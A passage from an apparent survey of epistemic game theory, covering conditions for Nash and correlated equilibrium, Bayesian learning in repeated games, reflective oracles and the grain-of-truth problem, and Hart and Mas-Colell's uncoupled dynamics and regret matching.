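μ(a) = Σ μ(G) · pᵢ(a | G), summed over the groups G in player i's partition,

where pᵢ(a | G) is the probability that player i gives to the profile a when his information is G. The players' beliefs have to fit one distribution where actions are concerned, but they may conflict on other matters, such as what Bob thinks Carol believes. In terms of bets, Barelli rules out only those that people could settle by looking at how the game was played.

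This is enough because the proof for three players uses the prior only to average probabilities of actions. If Ann's conjecture is the same wherever μ is positive, the formula again yields μ(a, b, c) = μ(a) · φ(b, c). Hellman's game of chicken, in which the drivers doubt each other's rationality, comes from one of Barelli's examples. The drivers have no common prior, because one gives positive probability to a state that the other excludes, but their beliefs are action-consistent. Action-consistency still excludes Ann's bet with Carol on whether the coins match, because looking at the coins would settle it.

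Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, impose their conditions on only some pairs of players. An earlier version, *Pairwise interactive knowledge and Nash equilibrium*, describes this as replacing common knowledge of the conjectures with common knowledge within pairs. If Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan stand in a ring, in that order, and only neighbours share such knowledge, Ann and Carol still agree about Bob because each agrees with Dan about him. If they stood in a line in the same order, Ann would be connected to Carol only through Bob, and the two could disagree about him. The pairs must therefore still connect the remaining players when any one player is removed.

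These conditions neither require nor imply that all the players believe one another to be rational. To show that Bob's equilibrium strategy is a best reply, it is enough that one other player knows Bob's conjecture and believes him rational. The remaining players share that player's conjecture about what Bob will do, so it does not matter whether they also believe him rational.

All these results assume that players know their own beliefs. Lederman drops this assumption in *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*. Many people could not say at what odds they would bet on an election, and Savage's axioms do not require them to know. One of Lederman's examples shows that even Aumann's theorem on correlated equilibrium can then fail:

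| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann: bottom** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

There are three equally likely states, and Ann always knows which one holds. She plays top at states 1 and 3 and bottom at state 2, while Bob always plays left. At state 2, Bob knows the state, and left gives him 3 while right gives him 0. At states 1 and 3, he considers only the true state and state 2 possible, so he thinks Ann is equally likely to play top or bottom. His expected payoff is then 1.5 from left and 1 from right. Bob is therefore rational at every state. Ann is too, because she gets 3 from either action when Bob plays left.

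But Ann plays top two thirds of the time. If a mediator told Bob to play left and nothing else, he would expect 1 from obeying and 4/3 from playing right, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. Aumann's proof fails because Bob's groups overlap, so state 2 is counted three times. At state 1, Bob could have ruled out state 2 if he had noticed that he was uncertain, since at state 2 he would have been certain.

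According to Lederman, a slight change to this example makes Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for three or more players fail. Both theorems hold again under a condition called local balancedness, which makes the averaging valid, but Lederman has not found an intuitive interpretation of it. If one assumes that the players' conjectures agree and are independent, local balancedness is not needed. Self-knowledge therefore matters for deriving agreement and independence from a common prior.

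### Two approaches from 2026

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, replace assumptions about what players know with conditions on a theory of play. For a two-player game, and for every smaller game left after removing some actions, such a theory names a set of plausible actions for each player. It must meet two conditions:

- Rationality: all of a player's plausible actions are best replies to one and the same belief about the opponent.
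- Inheritance: plausible actions remain plausible when implausible ones are removed.

These conditions lead to Nash equilibrium. Suppose we remove Bob's implausible actions. By inheritance, Ann's plausible actions remain plausible, so by rationality they are all best replies to one belief about Bob's plausible actions. Similarly, if we remove Ann's implausible actions instead, Bob's plausible actions are all best replies to one belief about Ann's plausible actions. Each belief therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, so the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. In almost all two-player games, the plausible actions are exactly those played with positive probability in this equilibrium.

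In Bernheim's three-by-three game, where every action is rationalizable, these conditions leave only middle and centre. Ann can justify top with one belief and bottom with another, but no single belief justifies both, because middle is better than either whenever top and bottom are equally good.

The result is most useful in zero-sum games, which almost always have a single equilibrium. Other games may leave a choice, as in chicken, where any of the three equilibria is allowed. Some games have a unique equilibrium but no theory that meets both conditions. The conditions also don't determine the probabilities players assign. In matching pennies, heads and tails are both plausible for both players, so Ann may still think heads has probability 0.6. Brandl and Brandt don't assume mutual knowledge of rationality, but they interpret inheritance as something the players mutually understand, which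 is still an assumption about how the players see each other.

*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) compares solution concepts by the axioms they satisfy. Under one axiom, a distribution of play that is acceptable for each of two payoff tables is also acceptable when the players are unsure which table applies. Another concerns duplicate actions, and a third excludes actions strictly dominated by another action. Brandl and Brandt (2024) showed that when players randomise independently, Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that satisfies axioms of this kind. When correlation is allowed, the 2024 axioms no longer distinguish between Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium.

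Brandl obtains correlated equilibrium alone by combining the three axioms with technical conditions and convexity, the requirement that a lottery between two acceptable distributions is also acceptable. Nash equilibrium satisfies all of these except convexity. Someone who accepts only Nash equilibria has to reject the public coin toss in chicken while accepting both of its possible results.

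## Whether Bayesian players can reason or learn their way to Nash equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems assume that players already know each other's conjectures. Players might gain that knowledge by playing the same game together many times, or by working out how the other must be thinking. The main positive result about learning from experience comes from Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players begin with private opinions about each other, update them by conditioning on what they see, and end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium. Researchers have since studied how much those initial opinions must contain.

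### Learning from repeated play

In an infinitely repeated game, the same players play the same game every day, and each sees what the others did. A strategy specifies an action, or probabilities over actions, after every possible history. Players add up their daily payoffs, multiplying a payoff's weight by a discount factor δ < 1 for each day of delay. Ann knows her own payoffs, has a prior over Bob's strategies, and always plays a best reply to her current beliefs. She need not know his payoffs or think him rational.

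The crucial assumption is about the priors. In an earlier version of the theorem for two players, Kalai and Lehrer required each prior to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the opponent's actual strategy positive probability.

To see why this helps, suppose that Bob's strategy involves no randomness and that Ann initially gives it probability 1/1000. Each time he acts, Ann updates by dividing her probability for his true strategy by the probability she had given to that action. If she had given the action probability 1/2 or less, her probability for the true strategy at least doubles. This can happen on at most nine days, because ten doublings would raise that probability to 2¹⁰/1000, which is more than 1. A similar argument limits her errors when his strategy is random.

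The 1993 theorem requires a slightly weaker condition, absolute continuity. Any event that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies must also have positive probability under each player's beliefs. With more than two players, each must also treat the others' strategies as independent. The players then learn to predict future play. For every ε > 0, there is a day after which they play approximately as in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, where nobody can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

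An equilibrium of the repeated game need not repeat an equilibrium of the single game. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Cooperation gives 2 a day, while a defector gets 6 once and 1 a day afterwards, so cooperating is a best reply if the discount factor δ is at least 4/5. The players' beliefs need to be correct only about what actually happens. If Ann wrongly expects Bob to punish a defection, she cooperates and never finds out that he would have forgiven it, so they play as they would in an equilibrium where the threat is real.

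The grain of truth condition can be met with a small class of strategies. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed day, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Ann's best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class, since after the first defection she can only expect more defection. This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. With Aumann's payoffs, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, unless Ann is very impatient, and that strategy is not in the class.

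Absolute continuity can also fail for beliefs that look open-minded. Suppose Bob shows heads every day, while Ann believes that he tosses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n heads she gives heads probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) on the next day, so her daily forecasts become accurate. But her prior probability for a run of n heads is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero as n grows, so she gives probability zero to heads forever, which is what actually happens. Absolute continuity is therefore not necessary for accurate daily forecasts, and later authors have worked with weaker kinds of learning.

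### Nachbar's conflict between learning and best replies

Bob's actual strategy is his best reply to his own beliefs, so Ann's prior must allow for the best replies of someone who is trying to predict her. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that this is hard to achieve without building agreement into the priors.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, recounts Nachbar's simplest example. Each player is certain that the other randomises every day with the same unknown probabilities, whatever has happened before. In matching pennies, Ann's best reply is then to count Bob's choices and show the side he seems more likely to show. Both players' choices therefore depend on history, although each is certain that the other's do not. Adding more complicated strategies to the priors makes the best replies more complicated too.

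Nachbar's general result concerns the class of strategies that the players consider possible. In games like matching pennies, no class has all of these properties:

- Learnability: if the players use any strategies in the class, each comes to predict the other's play.
- Caution and symmetry: if a strategy is in one player's class, simple translations of it are in the other's.
- Purity: for every random strategy in the class, there is a definite one that takes only actions to which the random one gives more than some minimum probability.
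- Consistency: the class contains an approximately best reply to each player's beliefs, and it remains one as play unfolds.

For any definite strategy Ann might use in matching pennies, caution and symmetry imply that Bob's class contains an "evil twin", the strategy that always shows the opposite of what hers prescribes. If Bob used it, Ann would learn to predict his coin and see that her strategy kept losing, so her strategy would no longer be a best reply to her beliefs. Every definite strategy has an evil twin, so none is consistent. Purity extends the argument to random strategies, because if a random strategy is a best reply, so is a definite one that uses only actions the random one could produce.

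The result applies whenever the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a definite action is below his minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold him to if he knows the opponent's mixed strategy. In matching pennies, the guaranteed payoff is −1 and the minmax payoff is 0. In the meeting-place game, where the players get 1 each if they meet, the two payoffs are 0 and 1/2, so the result applies to both games.

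Norman replies that learnability demands too much. Suppose Ann always goes to the first place and Bob plays her evil twin, always going to the second. They never meet, so both get nothing. If Bob had learned her habit and wanted to maximise his own payoff, he would join her. Ann therefore doesn't need to learn play that arises only if Bob acts against his own interest. Norman requires players to learn only the play that results from approximately best replies.

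The question is then what Ann gets from a definite action if Bob plays his own best reply. In the meeting-place game she gets 1, which is above her minmax payoff of 1/2, so the conflict disappears. Norman proves positive results for two coordination games, one with a uniform prior and bounded memory. In matching pennies Ann still gets −1, because an opponent who wants to win plays exactly as her evil twin would, so the conflict remains, at least when the players are impatient. This argument works for equilibria in which the players want to be predictable, but it gives little help with mixed equilibrium.

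### Foster and Young's game with unknown tastes

Nachbar's theorem places conditions on the class of strategies, so a different prior or method of learning might do better. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) allows any priors and any way of learning from observed play. Its game is matching pennies, except that each player is unsure of the other's payoffs.

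In their example, Ann and Bob play for treats. If both coins show heads, Bob buys Ann an ice cream, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If Ann shows heads and Bob tails, she buys him a cola, and if she shows tails and he shows heads, a bag of crisps. Neither knows how much the other values the treats or the money, and their tastes never change. Suppose for now that they care only about the current day, and that ten days have passed.

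1. As in ordinary matching pennies, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, so both players can predict well only if at least one of them intends to randomise.
2. A rational Bob randomises only if heads and tails are exactly equally good for him. If he gives probability 0.127 to Ann's showing heads, this requires

   0.127 · u(buying an ice cream) + 0.873 · u(eating crisps) = 0.127 · u(drinking a cola) + 0.873 · u(buying a milk shake).

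3. Bob's forecast can depend on the history but not on his own tastes, which tell him nothing about Ann's. Ten days allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 histories, so there are at most that many equations of this kind. If chance fixes his utilities by a draw from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

The same argument applies to Ann on all the other days, so at least one player predicts badly each day. The players also stay away from the mixed equilibrium, which would require both of them to be indifferent.

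James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the present. Foster and Young extend it to any discount factors below 1. In their theorem, each payoff in matching pennies gets a small independent error, drawn once from a continuous distribution before play begins. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of his forecasts tends to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. For almost all draws, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict and play does not come close to equilibrium. The same holds for any finite two-person zero-sum game whose equilibria all use every action.

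The argument is harder for patient players because they may choose an action for its effect on later days. If both learn to predict, there is some long stretch of days on which both forecast almost correctly. Each can secure about 0 by tossing a fair coin every day, and their gains nearly cancel, so both must expect about 0. If Bob were almost certain to show one particular side on some day, Ann could do better by winning nearly 1 that day and tossing coins afterwards. So both must randomise throughout the stretch, which makes Ann indifferent between showing heads on all of those days and showing tails on all of them. Raising both of her payoffs from heads by the same amount would break the tie. With her other tastes fixed, only one value of that amount can produce a tie, and that value has probability zero.

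Harsanyi used small private differences in taste to support mixed equilibrium, but here they undermine it. The two results are compatible because they use different standards for a correct forecast. Ann may correctly forecast how often people with Bob's possible tastes would show heads, and according to Foster and Young, Jordan showed that beliefs of this kind can converge to Nash equilibrium. But Bob has particular tastes and will make a definite choice, and Ann's forecast will often be far from that choice. Over a long enough period, heads and tails may also occur with their equilibrium frequencies even though neither player has learned to predict the other.

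The result also depends on perfect rationality, since Bob must choose the better action even if its advantage is tiny. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, players act on a hypothesis about their opponents, test it against recent play and replace it when it fails. Their strategies need only be approximately best replies. These players discard beliefs instead of updating them, so they are not Bayesians.

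### Reasoning before a single play

Zambrano (2005), in *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology*, extends Nachbar's argument to players who have no history to learn from and can only reason. Each player has a decision rule instead of a strategy for the repeated game. The rule specifies an action for every set of beliefs he might hold.

In Zambrano's first example, two firms each choose how much to produce. Suppose each is certain that the other will produce some fixed amount, whatever the other believes. A firm's most profitable output depends on how much it expects its rival to produce, so each firm's own rule for choosing output depends on its beliefs. Each is therefore wrong about the kind of rule the other uses. If the firms allow for rules that depend on beliefs about output, each firm's best reply also depends on what it thinks its rival believes, so they again use more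 complicated rules than the ones they consider possible.

The general theorem covers two-player games in which neither player has an action that is a best reply to everything the other might do. The set of rules that the players consider possible cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- It is diverse enough to include simple variants of every rule in it.
- For any pair of rules, there are beliefs that would let each player predict a choice the other might make.
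- It contains a rational rule for each player, one that picks an approximately best action under all the beliefs it covers.

A rational choice need not come from a rational rule. Suppose Ann and Bob get 3 each if they meet at the first place, 1 each if they meet at the second, and nothing otherwise. If Bob thinks Ann will go to the first place with probability 3/4, going there is his best choice. But a rule of going there whatever he believes is irrational, because if he thought she would go to the second place with probability 4/5, he would expect 0.6 from the first place and 0.8 from the second.

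Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems remain correct, but Zambrano argues that under these conditions they justify equilibrium only "by accident". Players may know each other's conjectures and be in equilibrium while being wrong about how the other decides.

The diversity condition is a stronger assumption than Zambrano suggests. It requires Ann to take seriously variants of Bob's rule with the actions swapped, many of which would have him make obviously bad choices. If she is certain that he would be rational whatever he believed, she has good reason to exclude these variants, and the theorem then doesn't apply, but she still has to find out what he believes.

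### Programs that can predict each other

Zambrano mentions related results by Ken Binmore and David Canning, who modelled players as computable procedures. The difficulty arises, for example, if Ann's program predicts Bob by running his program while his predicts her by running hers, because neither program ever finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, avoid this regress by giving all the programs access to a "reflective oracle".

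An oracle in this sense is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. A query consists of a program, an input and a number p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. When a program might run forever, the oracle also has some freedom in how to assign the missing probability.

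The oracle avoids a paradox because it may answer randomly when the probability in question is exactly 1/2. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. The program is in effect playing matching pennies against the oracle, and the solution is the game's mixed equilibrium.

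The strategies that programs with this oracle can carry out include every computable strategy. Because one can list the programs, a prior can give each of these strategies positive probability. The class also contains best replies to such beliefs. To choose between two actions whose values V₁ and V₂ lie between 0 and 1, a player takes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. The answer identifies the better action, or may be random if the two are equally good. Since the best replies are in the class, players who use them can have priors with a grain of truth.

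Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, complete this argument in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They write that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They construct a belief that gives sufficient weight to every strategy in the class and prove that Bayesian players who hold it satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition in any computable repeated game with known payoffs. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the present end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

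Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the construction because the construction violates the theorem's purity condition. One strategy in the class, S, asks the oracle on day t about the t-th program in the list and does the opposite of the answer. Every definite strategy in the class corresponds to some program in the list, so on at least one day it takes an action that S has no chance of taking that day.

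Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because it assumes that payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, where almost all numbers are uncomputable. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equally good. Wyeth and colleagues thus show that Bayesian players can learn a mixed equilibrium, but the players depend on the oracle for the exact ties that the equilibrium requires.

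If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. In an example by Leike and colleagues, Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Bob always shows heads. She wins two thirds of the time, and either could do better by responding to the other's pattern. But each has a prior that gives high probability to earning nothing ever again if they depart from their own pattern, so neither experiments. If they use Thompson sampling instead, they converge to approximate equilibrium. Each occasionally draws a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes them explore, but they no longer maximise expected payoff given their beliefs.

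### The shared oracle

There are many reflective oracles, and the players must all use the same one. Suppose that in the original meeting-place game, Ann's and Bob's programs each query an oracle about where the other is more likely to go, and then go there. One oracle can consistently answer "the first place" to both programs, and another can answer "the second". If Ann uses one and Bob the other, they go to different places. Each oracle's answers correctly describe what the programs would do if both consulted it, but not what they actually do. The choice of oracle therefore selects the equilibrium, which the players' rationality alone does not determine.

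If the game is repeated, Ann could learn a habit of Bob's as simple as always going to the second place. Repetition does not solve the general problem, because although the strategies available with any one oracle can be listed, those available with all possible oracles cannot. Bob's strategy may then not be among those Ann considers possible, in which case her beliefs no longer contain a grain of truth.

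*Infra-Bayesian haggling* criticizes the solution for picking a fixed point arbitrarily from an enormous space and requiring every player to pick the same one. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is critical and hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. An ordinary program can approximate some reflective oracles, with answers that eventually settle, but this doesn't give two strangers a way to choose the same one. The shared oracle raises much the same question as the common prior, since both require players to share something that their individual rationality does not provide.

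*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proposes to do without a complete description of the opponent. A player holds partial hypotheses, which may specify only which actions the other might take in some situations, and acts on the most promising one that the evidence has not yet refuted. If one of her hypotheses is true, her long-run payoff is at least what that hypothesis guarantees. The players need not share a prior or a set of hypotheses. But the proposal is meant to reach outcomes that no alternative would improve for everyone, rather than Nash equilibrium, and its claims about which outcomes two such players reach are still conjectures.

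## Hart and Mas-Colell: adjustment rules that reach correlated but not Nash equilibrium

The Bayesian players of the last section try to predict each other, and they need well-matched priors or a shared oracle to reach Nash equilibrium. Players might instead follow a simple rule, such as gradually shifting towards actions that would have given them higher payoffs in the past. In 2000, the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found such a rule under which average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game. Nobody had found a comparable rule for Nash equilibrium, and *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) explained this failure by what players know about each other's payoffs.

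### Uncoupled dynamics

In the 2003 model, time runs continuously and the players see each other's current mixed strategies. Each player's probabilities change at a rate given by a fixed rule:

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x, uᵢ)

Here x lists everyone's current mixed strategies, and uᵢ is player i's own payoff function. The rule is uncoupled because it does not include the other players' payoff functions. Ann may react to Bob's current strategy, but not to his payoff function. Her rule need not be sensible in any other way, or even raise her payoff.

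Without this restriction the problem is trivial. If x* is a game's only Nash equilibrium, the rule dx/dt = x* − x moves the players straight towards it from any starting point. But x* depends on everyone's payoffs, so a player who knows only her own cannot follow the rule. In matching pennies, Ann's equilibrium strategy depends entirely on Bob's payoffs.

The theorem covers deterministic rules that respond only to current strategies. The function F must be smooth and strongly stable at the equilibrium, which means that small disturbances die away exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell consider games with a single Nash equilibrium, where convergence should be easiest. They give examples for which every uncoupled rule of this kind fails to reach the Nash equilibrium from some starting point, either in the example itself or in a game with slightly different payoffs.

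### Three players who want to mismatch

One of the examples is a game James Jordan introduced in 1993. Ann, Bob and Carol each show heads or tails. Ann wants to differ from Bob, Bob from Carol, and Carol from Ann. Each player gets 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise.

No player can show one side for certain in equilibrium. If Ann showed heads for certain, Carol would show tails, Bob would show heads, and Ann would then prefer tails. So all three must randomise. Each is willing to do so only if indifferent between heads and tails, which requires all three to show heads with probability 1/2.

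Let x, y and z be the probabilities that Ann, Bob and Carol show heads. Suppose some uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in this game and in all games close to it.

1. Change Carol's payoffs slightly, so that she gets c instead of 1 when she shows heads and Ann shows tails. She now expects c(1 − x) from heads and x from tails, so she is indifferent when x = c/(1 + c). The other payoffs are unchanged, and the only equilibrium of the new game is (c/(1 + c), 1/2, 1/2).
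2. With a suitable c, Ann's equilibrium probability can take any value x near 1/2. The players must stay at an equilibrium once they reach it, so in that game Ann's rate of change at (x, 1/2, 1/2) is zero.
3. Ann's own payoffs are the same in all these games, so an uncoupled rule moves her in the same way in all of them. In Jordan's original game, too, her rate of change is zero at (x, 1/2, 1/2) for every x near 1/2.
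4. So when the others are at 1/2, a small change in Ann's own probability has no effect on how she adjusts it. The same argument applies to Bob and Carol.

The Jacobian matrix records how each player's rate of change responds to a small change in each player's probability. By step 4, its diagonal entries are all zero at the equilibrium. Their sum equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how fast small disturbances grow or shrink. Strong stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, so the sum would have to be negative. It is zero, which is a contradiction. ∎

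Suppose Ann has drifted to 0.52 while Bob and Carol are at 1/2. In Jordan's game she should return to 1/2, but if Carol's prize were slightly larger, 0.52 would be exactly right. Ann's own payoffs and the others' current strategies are the same in both games, so she cannot use them to tell which one she is playing. She has nothing to react to until Carol has reacted to her and Bob has reacted to Carol.

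A simple rule shows the result. Heads is the better choice for a player when the next player shows heads less than half the time, so let each player adjust accordingly:

dx/dt = 1/2 − y, dy/dt = 1/2 − z, dz/dt = 1/2 − x.

The eigenvalues are the three cube roots of −1. Two of them have real part 1/2, so almost every small disturbance spirals outward.

This is the indifference problem of mixed equilibrium in another form. A player's own payoffs do not determine her equilibrium probabilities, so she cannot use them to work out how to correct those probabilities. Hart and Mas-Colell note that the diagonal sum is zero at any equilibrium where all players use all their actions, provided the payoffs can vary in suitable ways.

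The theorem also applies to pure equilibria. In another of their examples, Ann and Bob each choose a point in a disc, and near the centre each wants to be at twice the other's position. The only equilibrium has both at the centre, where each has a single best reply. If Bob stays at some point near the centre, an uncoupled rule must leave Ann at rest at twice his position, because that pair of points is the equilibrium of some nearby game. But if both move, the point each is moving towards also moves. Along any one direction, with Ann at x and Bob at y, the simplest such rule is dx/dt = 2y − x and dy/dt = 2x − y. Adding the equations gives d(x + y)/dt = x + y, so the sum of their positions grows exponentially and they leave the centre.

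Earlier theorists, starting with Lloyd Shapley in 1964, had shown that particular kinds of rule fail to reach Nash equilibrium. Those rules all moved players roughly towards higher payoffs, which left open the possibility that a different kind of rule would succeed. The 2003 theorem excludes this possibility for smooth rules without memory.

### Regret matching

The rule that leads to correlated equilibrium is also uncoupled, but it uses chance and the history of play. Hart and Mas-Colell call it regret matching in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. The players play a game repeatedly, and each knows his own payoffs and sees what everyone does.

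Suppose that player i's last action was j. For each alternative k, he works out how much higher his average payoff would have been if he had played k on every past day on which he played j, with the others' actions unchanged. After t days this is

D(j, k) = (1/t) · Σ [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ)], summed over the days on which he played j,

where a₋ᵢ stands for what the others did that day. His regret R(j, k) equals D(j, k) if that is positive and zero otherwise. The next day he switches to k with probability R(j, k)/μ, and if he does not switch to anything he plays j again. The constant μ is large enough that he always has some chance of repeating his last action.

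In chicken, μ = 4 is large enough. Suppose Ann and Bob both dare on the first day and crash. Each would have got 2 instead of 0 by yielding, so each has a regret of 2 and switches to yielding with probability 2/4 = 1/2.

Suppose that on the second day Ann yields and Bob dares again. Ann has yielded only on that day, when daring would have lowered her payoff by 2, so she has no regret and will yield again. Bob has dared on both days. Yielding would have raised his payoff by 2 on the first day and lowered it by 1 on the second, so his regret is (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2, and he switches with probability 1/8.

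If Bob does switch, both yield on the third day and get 6. Daring would have gained Ann 1 that day but cost her 2 the day before, so she still has no regret. Bob has yielded only once, and daring that day would have given him 7 instead of 6. His regret is 1/3, and he returns to daring with probability 1/12. If instead he keeps daring on the third day, yielding on all three days would have changed his total by 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Neither driver then has any regret, so Ann keeps yielding and Bob keeps daring forever.

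Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if all players use regret matching, then with probability one the long-run frequencies of the action profiles approach the set of correlated equilibria.

### Why regrets disappear

Let z(a) be the share of past days on which the players chose the action profile a. Grouping the days by what the others did turns the formula for regret into

D(j, k) = Σ z(j, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ)], summed over all a₋ᵢ.

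This is the incentive constraint for recommendation j and deviation k, with the sign reversed. So z is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has any regret. The remaining step is to show that regrets shrink to zero.

Hart and Mas-Colell first prove this for a related rule. Each day, player i draws his action from a distribution q that satisfies

Σ q(k) · R(k, j) = q(j) · Σ R(j, k) for every action j, with both sums over k.

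Hart and Schmeidler's proof that correlated equilibria exist uses the same balancing condition, with the challenger's probabilities where regrets appear here. If Ann's regrets are 0.3 for having yielded and 0.1 for having dared, she again yields with probability 1/4, and the gains and losses from switching cancel out, whatever Bob does. If he yields, for example, the expected effect of switching, weighted by her regrets, is 0.3 × 1/4 × 1 − 0.1 × 3/4 × 1 = 0.

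This cancellation keeps regrets from building up. Ann's running totals, before dividing by t, can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Each day the point moves a distance of at most C. Because of the cancellation, the expected step is at right angles to the direction of her positive regrets. By Pythagoras's theorem, such a step adds on average no more than C² to the squared size of those regrets. After t days the squared size is at most about C²t, so the size is at most about C√t. Dividing by t gives an average regret of at most about C/√t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. An older theorem by the statistician David Blackwell makes this argument precise.

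Regret matching is simpler because the player does not have to calculate q. After a long history, one more day hardly changes his average regrets, so for many days in a row he switches between actions with nearly constant probabilities. Over such a stretch, the frequency of each action is about equal to its probability under q. The proof applies the geometric argument to these stretches instead of to single days.

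Regret matching is simpler than using q, but an opponent who knows that a player is using it could keep that player's regrets positive. A player who uses q gets rid of his regrets whatever the others do.

The chance of repeating the last action is essential. Suppose Ann and Bob go to different places in the meeting-place game, and a player with any regret always switches. They both keep switching and miss each other forever. No distribution over the two ways of missing each other is a correlated equilibrium. With regret matching, one of them sooner or later stays put while the other switches, and they meet.

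Average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, but it need not settle at any particular one. In chicken, for example, it can never settle at the equal-thirds distribution. Both drivers strictly prefer to obey under that distribution, so once average play was close enough to it, neither would have any regret. They would then repeat one pair of actions forever, and average play would move away. In matching pennies the only correlated equilibrium is the mixed Nash equilibrium, so average play does approach it. But when their regrets are small, the players show the same side for long stretches rather than tossing a fair coin each round.

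A cruder version compares a player's average payoff with what he would have got from playing one fixed action on all past days. This leads to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Adjustment rules can also work with much less information. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell study players who see only their own payoffs and do not even know how many others are playing. To estimate what another action would have earned, a player uses his payoffs from the days when he played it.

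### The conservation of coordination

Players can reach correlated equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs, which is surprising because correlated equilibrium, unlike Nash equilibrium, involves coordination. In a footnote to the 2003 article, Hart and Mas-Colell proposed a "Coordination Conservation Law", not to be taken too literally, which says that if the equilibrium concept contains no coordination, the dynamic must contain some. By this reasoning, since players act independently in a Nash equilibrium, the process that leads them there has to coordinate them, as the straight-line rule does by using everyone's payoffs.

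Correlated equilibrium allows the players' actions to depend on each other, and an uncoupled rule can produce such dependence. Hart and Mas-Colell (2012), in *Simple Adaptive Strategies*, attribute it to the history of play, which everyone sees. The drivers in the example randomise separately each day, but after a crash both are more likely to yield. Each driver draws different conclusions from the same history because their regrets differ, so the dependence can be more complex than what a public coin toss would produce.

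Jordan's game shows how much easier it is to reach correlated equilibrium than Nash equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks one of the six outcomes in which the three coins are not all alike, each with probability 1/6. A player told to show heads believes the next player will show tails with probability 2/3, and so obeys. Each player's expected payoff is 2/3, compared with 1/2 in the Nash equilibrium, so a process that never settles at the Nash equilibrium may still give every player a good payoff.

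The law is a useful summary of the two theorems, but it cannot predict much on its own. It gives no measure of coordination, and when a rule reaches Nash equilibrium, one can usually find some feature of that rule to call coordination. For example, uncoupled rules reach Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell explain that in such games a player who knows her own payoffs also knows her opponent's.

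### What this means for Bayesian rationality

The 2003 theorem is about reaching Nash equilibrium and does not assume that players are rational or have beliefs, so it does not refute a Bayesian account of Nash equilibrium. In Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest result, rational players who know their own payoffs and each other's actions are already in equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that an uncoupled rule can use the same information and still never converge, and they conclude that converging to equilibrium is more demanding than being in it. Aumann and Brandenburger's players know what the others are doing at the moment they act, but in a dynamic the others are also adjusting, so an adjustment that suits their present strategies may not suit their next ones.

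The theorem also does not cover Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian learners, who use the whole history of play and whose priors may contain much information about what the others want. But it undermines a common informal defence of Nash equilibrium, that players who understand their own interests and watch each other will eventually reach equilibrium. Anyone who relies on this defence has to say what else the players know, or how they use chance and memory.

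Hart's later statements are similarly careful. In *Dynamics and Equilibrium* (2008), he writes that uncoupledness "severely limits" the possibilities of converging to Nash equilibrium, while simple rules lead to correlated equilibrium, a concept that "embodies full rationality". The claim about full rationality relies on Aumann's 1987 theorem. In *Adaptive Heuristics*, Hart describes such simple rules as a bridge between rational and behavioural viewpoints.

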